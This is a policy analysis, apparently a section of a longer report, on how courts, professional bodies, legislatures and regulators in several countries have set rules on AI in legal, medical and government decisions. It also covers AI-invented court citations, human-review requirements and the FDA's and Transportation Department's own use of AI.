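Courts in Colombia and India have limited how judges may use AI. In January 2023, a Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT, released two months earlier, in a case about medical care for an autistic child. The country's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024 and held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning or decision. It found no violation of due process because the judge had decided the case before consulting ChatGPT. In July 2025, the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala barred judges in its lower courts from using AI to reach any finding or judgment.

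### Medical boards

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them. Their umbrella group, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted a statement on AI in April 2024. Under the statement, doctors are responsible for the care they give with AI's help and should be able to justify following or rejecting an AI recommendation. This addresses the real danger of automation bias by giving doctors some incentive to look for a reason to agree with the AI.

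But the federation has no power over doctors, and few of its member boards appear to have written AI rules since. Legislatures have imposed most of doctors' specific duties on AI. California's medical board, for example, enforces a state law on telling patients about AI-written messages. Boards can also discipline a doctor for negligent care whatever tool the doctor used, but they usually act on complaints, after a patient has noticed the harm.

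Counting from ChatGPT's release makes the medical profession look quicker to respond to AI than it was. Hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model from 2018, so the federation's statement came between five and six years after the model's release.

### How long the rules took and what they do

| Rule | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Who it covers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starr's standing order | May 2023 | 6 | Lawyers before one judge | Requires checks |
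| *Mata* sanctions | June 2023 | 7 | The lawyers in one case | Requires checks |
| California bar guidance | November 2023 | 12 | The state's lawyers | Advises |
| English judges' guidance | December 2023 | 12 | Judges in England and Wales | Advises |
| Florida bar opinion | January 2024 | 14 | The state's lawyers | Advises |
| Medical boards' statement | April 2024 | 17 | Member boards and their doctors | Advises |
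| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | July 2024 | 20 | American lawyers | Advises |
| Colombian ruling | August 2024 | 20 | The country's judges | Reserves decisions |
| Kerala policy | July 2025 | 32 | Lower courts in one Indian state | Reserves decisions |
| US federal judges' guidance | July 2025 | 32 | Federal judges and staff | Advises |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Not in force | More than 48 | Evidence in federal courts | Would require checks |

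Eight of the ten completed responses came within 20 months, which is fast for institutions known for being slow. But six of the ten are only advisory. Two reserve decisions for people, and both come from outside the United States.

In the United States, the binding rules that were issued quickly covered very few people. Judge Starr could bind the lawyers in his own courtroom by signing a one-page order. The ABA's guidance addressed the whole profession but was not binding. The attempt to write Rule 707 shows that a binding national rule can take much longer.

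### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Federal judges already test whether an expert witness's methods are reliable. They may not apply that test to an AI system's conclusion if nobody calls an expert, for instance when the witness reporting a facial recognition match only ran the program. Under the proposed rule, whoever offered such evidence would have to show that it met the standards for expert testimony.

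The federal courts' advisory committee on evidence began considering AI in 2023 and agreed in November 2024 to develop rules (Law360, *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, 2024). In May 2025 it voted 8 to 1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and on May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to go ahead for now.

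The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, gives the reasons in a memo to the courts' main rules committee (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" covered too much. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors and others were already offering AI evidence without experts. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need an expert to vouch for it. The committee's new draft would ordinarily require one, but would let a court accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances.

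The committee then arranged for outside experts to examine the draft. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away, at least 77 months after ChatGPT's release.

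Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks American evidence rules are mostly adequate for AI. But he argues in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin looks to the hearsay rule for a solution. Furman's committee doubts that it applies, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine software.

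The committee is handling deepfakes (fabricated audio or video) differently, by drafting a rule to keep in reserve so that it can act without delay if courts need one. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Preparing early makes sense when a committee is this slow, and it resembles Liu's advice to have responses ready. But the committee has not said how many deepfake cases would trigger the rule, and adopting it would still require public comment and further approvals.

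### Invented citations since the rules

Court records are a rare way to check whether people obey these rules. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It held 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 by November 2026. In October, about two-thirds of the cases were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company.

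Most of these decisions therefore came after the bars and the ABA had advised lawyers to check AI's work. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite standing orders, formal opinions and training courses. In June 2025, England's High Court similarly warned that guidance alone was not enough to stop lawyers from misusing AI.

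The rising count does not show that people became more careless, however. The number of recorded cases also depends on how many filings people write with AI, and on how often courts notice the errors and write about them. These invented figures show how far the count and the rate can diverge:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
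| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Share that a court catches and writes about | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 500 | 1,000 | 800 |

In this example, the count doubles between the first and second years while the error rate halves. In the third year the count falls by a fifth, although the error rate stays the same, because judges no longer write about every case. Real courts may have gone through similar stages. Use of AI grew quickly, opposing lawyers learned to look for fake citations, and Charlotin only started collecting cases in April 2025.

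The count may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which would mean the technology improved more than people's habits did.

Late additions could explain some of the decline. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for the years before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so about 230 older cases must have been added later. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 eventually grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 499, more than the first quarter's current count. Charlotin may now find new cases faster than in the database's first year, which would make the increase smaller.

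Hicks notes that most of the invented-citation cases in the database involve people representing themselves, whom bar guidance does not cover. Lee, a British barrister, classifies 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) as involving self-represented parties and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that such figures cannot show which group makes more mistakes, since nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI.

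Lawyers still appear often in Charlotin's database, despite the penalties. In American decisions from late April and early May 2026, it lists payments by lawyers of $1,000 to $17,200. Some of these lawyers had used products made for legal research, where a person might expect fewer errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of such products' answers. *Handling Hallucinations* also mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, which lawyers already had a duty to do.

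Training does not reliably solve the problem either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with invented quotations attributed to real cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When told of the error, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

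All this is weak evidence that the rules failed, because nobody knows how many invented citations there would have been without them. Charlotin considers the number of cases small, and American courts handle millions a year. Comparing similar courts with and without AI orders would be a better test. The federal judiciary would have difficulty making this comparison because the Administrative Office does not systematically track action against AI errors in court filings nationwide.

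### Errors in judges' own orders

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew decisions that their staff had prepared with AI. An intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT against chambers policy, and a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity to draft a temporary restraining order. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two orders included misquoting state law, naming people who did not appear in the case and attributing fake quotes to defendants.

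Both incidents happened before the national guidance for judges came out on July 31, so they don't show whether judges follow it. But they show how a stricter rule worked in practice, since Neals's policy reserved research and drafting for people, which no American rule in the table does. In a letter about the incident, Neals (2025) explains that he had given staff the policy only verbally and has since put it in writing.

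Both judges wrote that staff had released an early draft before the usual review. In each case a party's lawyers then pointed out the mistakes. If the AI had cited real cases accurately, the intern's use of ChatGPT might never have become known.

The corrections deal mainly with accuracy. In Wingate (2025), the judge reports that a second clerk must now independently review every draft and staff print and attach each cited case. These checks should catch invented cases, but they are less likely to reveal whether the clerk, the judge or the software first decided who should win.

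Similar errors have reached decisions elsewhere. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. The next month Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case with invented citations. Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as users of AI.

### Old duties and the question of delegation

Arguably, lawyers barely needed new rules. A lawyer who cited an invented case in 1990 would have broken the same duties of competence and honesty as the lawyers in *Mata*. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a certification rule for AI in November 2023 but dropped it the following June, reminding lawyers that they already had to check their filings. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that the federal trial court for eastern Virginia will not issue AI standing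 orders either. If so, the months in the table measure only how long professional bodies took to explain existing duties.

This is a good account of invented citations, but they are unusually easy to police. It is easy to check whether a cited case exists, the other side gains by checking, and the evidence stays in the court file. Delegating judgment to AI leaves no comparable trace. If a lawyer files an argument that AI chose, and every citation is correct, neither the court nor the client can tell whether the lawyer considered any other argument. Medicine has no error as easy to detect as a fake citation, because patient records are private and a poor recommendation can look like an ordinary medical opinion.

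Older laws reserve some decisions for people. For example, only a judge can enter a judgment, and licensing laws limit who may give legal advice. But these laws protect people's formal control over decisions without ensuring that they have control in practice.

The record therefore supports the third premise for visible errors in legal filings, where existing duties applied immediately and courts enforced them within seven months. It gives much less support on how much of a decision a professional may hand over to AI, which is where the premise matters most. American professional bodies have said that judgment must stay with people, but they have not explained how anyone would prove that it did.

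A rule that protected effective control would have to create proof of who made the decision. A court could require judges to record a tentative ruling, with brief reasons, before they open an AI draft, and a bar could require lawyers to keep their prompts and early drafts for inspection. The outcome of the Colombian case depended on the judge having decided before consulting ChatGPT. A judge who read the AI's answer first and then agreed with it would find it much harder to show who had made the decision.

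## Laws that reserve decisions for people, and their delays

Legislatures can do more than bar associations to reserve decisions for people. They can forbid insurers to deny treatment unless a doctor made the decision, and penalize companies that ignore the rule. The EU has restricted fully automated decisions since the 1990s, and several American states have passed laws on AI decisions since 2024. But both the EU and Colorado have postponed laws they had already passed.

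### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A 1995 EU directive contained a similar right. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

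The word "solely" creates a way around the rule, since a bank could pay a clerk to sign every refusal. European data protection authorities try to prevent this with guidance under which human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, which had dismissed drivers after software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had.

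In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some cases where a person makes the final decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

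The ruling matters for gradual disempowerment because it can bring a recommendation, the third level of delegation, under a law written for decisions that software makes alone, even when a person formally makes the final decision. But the court did not define how heavily that person must rely on the recommendation for the law to apply. Suppose two lenders each receive 100 poor scores. One refuses 97 of the applicants, and the other studies their payslips and refuses 60. Article 22 probably covers the scores sent to the first lender, but the second is a harder case. Even 97 refusals would not prove that the first lender relied heavily on the scores, since a careful loan officer might independently agree with an accurate score.

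Legislatures can also take such a right away. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but a 2025 law allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can ask for human intervention afterward.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to screen job applicants, assess credit, decide on public benefits or help judges apply the law. The act does not cover military AI.

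Under Article 14, companies must design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role.

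These duties mostly ensure that a person could intervene, but a caseworker with the training and authority to reverse any recommendation might have 200 cases a day and never reverse one. The act comes closest to reserving a decision for a person in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

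### American laws on health care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to review requests for treatment. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also let regulators inspect the software.

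This is a clear decision right because it specifies both the decision and the qualifications of the person who must make it. Software can still approve a request, so the law protects patients against wrongful denials without slowing approvals. A similar Arizona law, which passed in 2025 and took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent judgment.

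Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on therapy that took effect the day the governor signed it. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy in the state, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients in a therapeutic role, or detect emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

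The ban on AI talking to clients is easier to enforce than the rule on treatment plans. An investigator can open an app and see whether it offers therapy, but can't tell from an approved plan whether the therapist studied it for 20 minutes or 20 seconds. The law also leaves room for general chatbots, since people can use them for therapy even if the company doesn't advertise them that way. A 2026 Colorado law addresses part of this problem by prohibiting the presentation of chatbot output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

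### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has used its authority over medical practice to let AI make a decision that normally needs a clinician. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. In January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, at $4 per renewal. The pilot excludes controlled painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder, and the system must refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

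Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before they go to a pharmacy. After that, the system can renew prescriptions without prior review. Even if all 250 were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals (at that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 cases is about 5%). The check can catch common errors but not rare, dangerous ones. Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but that is weak evidence that it can judge whether a long-term patient should stay on the same drug.

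Before anyone depended on the pilot, Utah limited it to a narrow decision, set conditions and kept the power to end it. In this respect, the state did what skeptics of gradual disempowerment hope institutions will do. The pilot may also help patients whose prescriptions lapse because they cannot get an appointment. But it shows that an agreement between one office and one company can set aside licensing laws, which had looked like a lasting source of delay.

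### The AI Act's new dates

The high-risk duties in the AI Act were supposed to start in August 2026 for most systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its approval on June 29, 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which appear here beside those for Colorado's law:

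| Rules | Original start | Current start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone systems (hiring, education, essential services) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI Act, AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Colorado's AI law | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027, in a narrower form | 11 months |

The main official reason for the European delay is a lack of technical standards. The act sets general goals, such as accuracy and human oversight, and companies that follow official standards can presume that they comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April 2025 and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. That month they published the first standard, on quality management,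 while the others were still in development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the delay as a way to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

This argument is reasonable for a company that must prove its hiring software is accurate enough. It is much weaker for the duties in Article 26, because a benefits office does not need a technical standard to give a trained employee the authority to overrule software. Legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed only the technical ones.

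Critics fault the delay for opposite reasons. Civil society groups and trade unions objected that the Omnibus would weaken protections before people had a chance to use them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, but considers the changes more cosmetic than real because they give Brussels more time without making the rules any easier to follow.

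The delay also has a lasting effect on which systems the act covers. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although the original text required those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. A private employer that buys hiring software in 2027 may therefore be able to keep using it without the software having to comply. Each month of delay adds more such systems, and they will often be the ones organizations find hardest to replace.

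### Colorado's three start dates

Colorado passed one of the first broad American laws on AI decisions in May 2024. It was to take effect on February 1, 2026, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*. In August 2025 legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that starts on January 1, 2027, so the original law never took effect.

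The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI and to assess its impact every year. Businesses complained about the cost, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that technology companies would avoid the state. The replacement drops both duties and focuses on notices, corrections and human review. Once legislators had a compromise, the bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and went from introduction to signature in 13 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The two years of delay were therefore due mainly to disagreement rather than slow procedure.

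The new law covers AI that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. A company must notify people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the AI's role, and the person can ask for "meaningful human review." The text in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is unusually specific about what this means. The reviewer must:

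- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output

This comes closer to protecting effective control than most of the rules for lawyers and judges. But companies need only offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable." The law also exempts most decisions by hospitals and other organizations covered by federal health privacy law. It exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarize or draft information for human review, too, so a law like this might not cover the faulty Copilot summary in the British social care case.

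The attorney general must finish detailed rules by the law's start date. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required companies to give specific reasons for a decision, so a bank could not just cite its internal policies. A company that could not accurately explain the main reasons for the AI's influence would break the law. If the final rules include that requirement, it could keep some opaque systems out of these decisions.

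Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for businesses' duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance. Companies have a fair complaint if they see the final rules only weeks before they must follow them, but a further year would put the start almost two years after the original date. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules in October 2026.

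California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business without such a reviewer must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. Colorado's law applies even when a person makes the final decision, if AI materially influenced it.

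### Federal attempts to override state laws

State laws also face a challenge from the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. In December President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's law and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

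Colorado soon faced such a challenge. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Enforcement was on hold by the time Polis signed the replacement three weeks later. Legislators had already been negotiating for two years, though the lawsuit may have pushed them to act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case could still delay the new law.

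A federal override of state AI laws has some support in both parties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block certain state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Supporters of a national standard argue that companies cannot easily follow 50 different sets of rules. The draft targets state laws on developing AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Laws on who may deny treatment regulate the use of AI, so they might survive, depending on how courts read the final wording.

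Congress had passed none of these proposals by the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses. States had continued to regulate AI, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law from the new Congress must survive a veto by a president who favors light regulation. From January 2027, a federal law overriding state AI laws will need Democratic votes, and a strict national law will need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. EPIC argues that no president or federal agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That leaves the courts as the administration's most likely route to blocking state laws for now.

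### What makes a reserved decision enforceable

To enforce a law that reserves a decision for a person, a regulator or court must be able to find out who decided and how. This takes four things: a named decider, enough time for the review, records, and a right of appeal. The main laws provide them unevenly:

| Law | Decider | Time for review | Records | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person with authority to change the result | No minimum | General duty to show compliance | Right to contest most permitted automated decisions |
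| EU AI Act | Trained overseer | No minimum | Logs for six months | Explanation and complaint |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed, competent clinician | No minimum | Software open to inspection | Independent medical review |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Trained reviewer with authority | No minimum | Three years | Human review, if commercially reasonable |

California has the strongest rule on identifying who made a decision. Under an older state law, an insurer that refuses a request must give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call and ask what that person read, which would be much harder if the decision came from an anonymous "clinical team."

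No law in the table sets a minimum time for review, and a rushed review can become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the requests would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over two months. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures that patients had already received. A legislature could limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in a day, which would be easier to check than whether each reviewer thought independently. Insurers might resist such a limit because of its considerable cost.

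Records can show whether a review was genuine, but only if they cover the reviewer as well as the software. Colorado requires companies to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance, and gives software versions and change logs as examples. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the draft rules, proposes recording what human reviewers considered. An inspector could then see if a reviewer had never opened the applicant's payslips, or had confirmed 1,000 decisions in a row.

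A right of appeal lets the person with the most reason to look for a mistake ask for a review, but many people will not use it. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond. If people appealed the same share of 10,000 AI-influenced denials, a company would review 600 and nobody would recheck the other 9,400. Someone therefore also needs to inspect decisions that nobody appeals.

In Colorado, the attorney general does that work, because the new law gives individuals no new right to sue. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking it to court. For the law's first budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's department an extra $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days of work a week.

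## Regulators that use AI in their own work

Colorado's legislators provided little staff time for their AI law, and a regulator that short of staff has an obvious reason to use AI itself. Three American agencies already use it in their central work. The FDA uses it to review medical products, the Department of Transportation to write regulations, and CMS, through contractors, to decide which treatments Medicare will pay for. AI could help agencies notice harm and write rules sooner, but it could also make them dependent on the technology and the companies they are supposed to oversee.

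### Elsa at the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which searches the agency's documents to answer questions. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that staff use it to summarize reports of side effects, compare product labels, review plans for clinical trials and identify high-priority targets for inspection. Most of this is retrieval and drafting, but when Elsa identifies inspection targets, it is recommending what the agency should inspect.

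RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, promoted Elsa, the agency's AI tool, by saying that a reviewer had used it to do two to three days' work in six minutes. His account didn't include how long it took to check the result. Some other employees found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others said it gave wrong answers (Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*).

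In July 2025 three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Futurism reports that another complained of losing time to the extra vigilance Elsa required. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, acknowledged that Elsa had the same problem as other language models (The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*). The employees' accounts were few, anonymous and from Elsa's first weeks, so they are weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes today. But they do show that Elsa saves time only when checking its work takes less time than doing the work without it.

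By December 2025, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily, according to internal data cited by the FDA. MedCity News (2026) gives 70% as the share with access to Elsa, which would be much weaker evidence of use. In December the agency also introduced AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, for work such as reviewing products before sale, checking reviews and planning inspections. A spokesperson said the agents make no regulatory decisions and that staff validate everything before it enters an official action (Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*). Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that she did not believe Elsa was used for final decisions, but that the agency disclosed too little about how it used AI.

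In May 2026, the FDA combined more than 40 sources of application data into one platform and began connecting Elsa to it, which made Elsa harder to avoid. Walsh said Elsa would soon be the main way to access the agency's systems and data. The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analysis and uses of the output, but its announcement gives no error rates. Athni warns that a mistake in a shared platform can spread through the whole review process, and that reviewers who read less of the original evidence may get worse at judging it.

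Verification also requires staff. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some the next month. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary and Walsh had both left by July, and Fakhouri said it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. The FDA has appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*).

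### A forced change of model

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how easily the FDA could change suppliers, because Elsa ran mainly on Claude. Within days of President Trump's February 2026 order, the health department told staff to stop using Claude, and the FDA began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini. One FDA employee said the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts," including a year of training reviewers to write prompts (NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*).

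Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, explain that Elsa's developers had adjusted its document search and instructions to suit Claude, so changing the model meant rebuilding and retesting the whole system. They also warn that if the FDA reviewed one application partly with each model, the official record could contain inconsistent analysis, which a company could use to challenge the decision in court.

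By late May the FDA had moved Elsa from Claude to Gemini, replacing its main AI supplier in about three months. Its May announcement does not compare the two models' accuracy. The rest of the health department found it harder to give up Claude. A court paused Trump's order on March 26, and in October the department announced that it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without competitive bidding because only Claude could meet its needs.

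Those needs included chat, drafting and summaries, which other suppliers also offer. Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about $1 deals, called the notice an apparent admission of dependence (FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026)). The notice is stronger evidence of lock-in than an ordinary renewal, because the department argued that it could not switch. But officials who only wanted to avoid the work of running a competition would have had reason to argue the same thing, and the department still plans to hold a competition.

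### Regulations drafted in 30 days

The Department of Transportation, which regulates the safety of cars, trucks, trains, aircraft and pipelines, plans to draft its rules with Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, called it the first agency "fully enabled to use AI to draft rules," according to meeting notes ProPublica obtained in January 2026. Zerzan said the department wanted "good enough" rules and did not need perfect or even very good ones. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials apparently believe AI can do 80% to 90% of the work.

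The Transportation Department aims to take a regulation from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. At a demonstration for staff, a presenter reportedly described most of the explanatory text published with regulations as "word salad" that Gemini could write (Undark (2026)). But agencies use that text to give their reasons for a rule, and American courts can strike down the rule if those reasons are inadequate. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the department's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone.

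Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules written with AI (SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. Using AI to write the text is not itself the legal problem, since an official who had weighed the evidence could have AI draft a good explanation of the decision. But the explanation may not survive a challenge if AI supplies the reasons after officials have chosen the outcome, or if officials adopt reasons they have not examined.

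Faster drafting also shortens only part of the process. Suppose a rule takes 25 months: 12 to draft, three for White House review, two for public comment, and eight to answer the comments and finish the rule. Cutting the drafting to one month would reduce the total to 14. If a court then struck the rule down after 18 months and the department spent another 14 replacing it, a valid rule would arrive after 46 months. If rules drafted by hand always survived, AI would save time on average only if courts struck down fewer than about 34% of the AI-drafted ones (the 11 months saved on each rule divided by the 32 months added when one is struck down).

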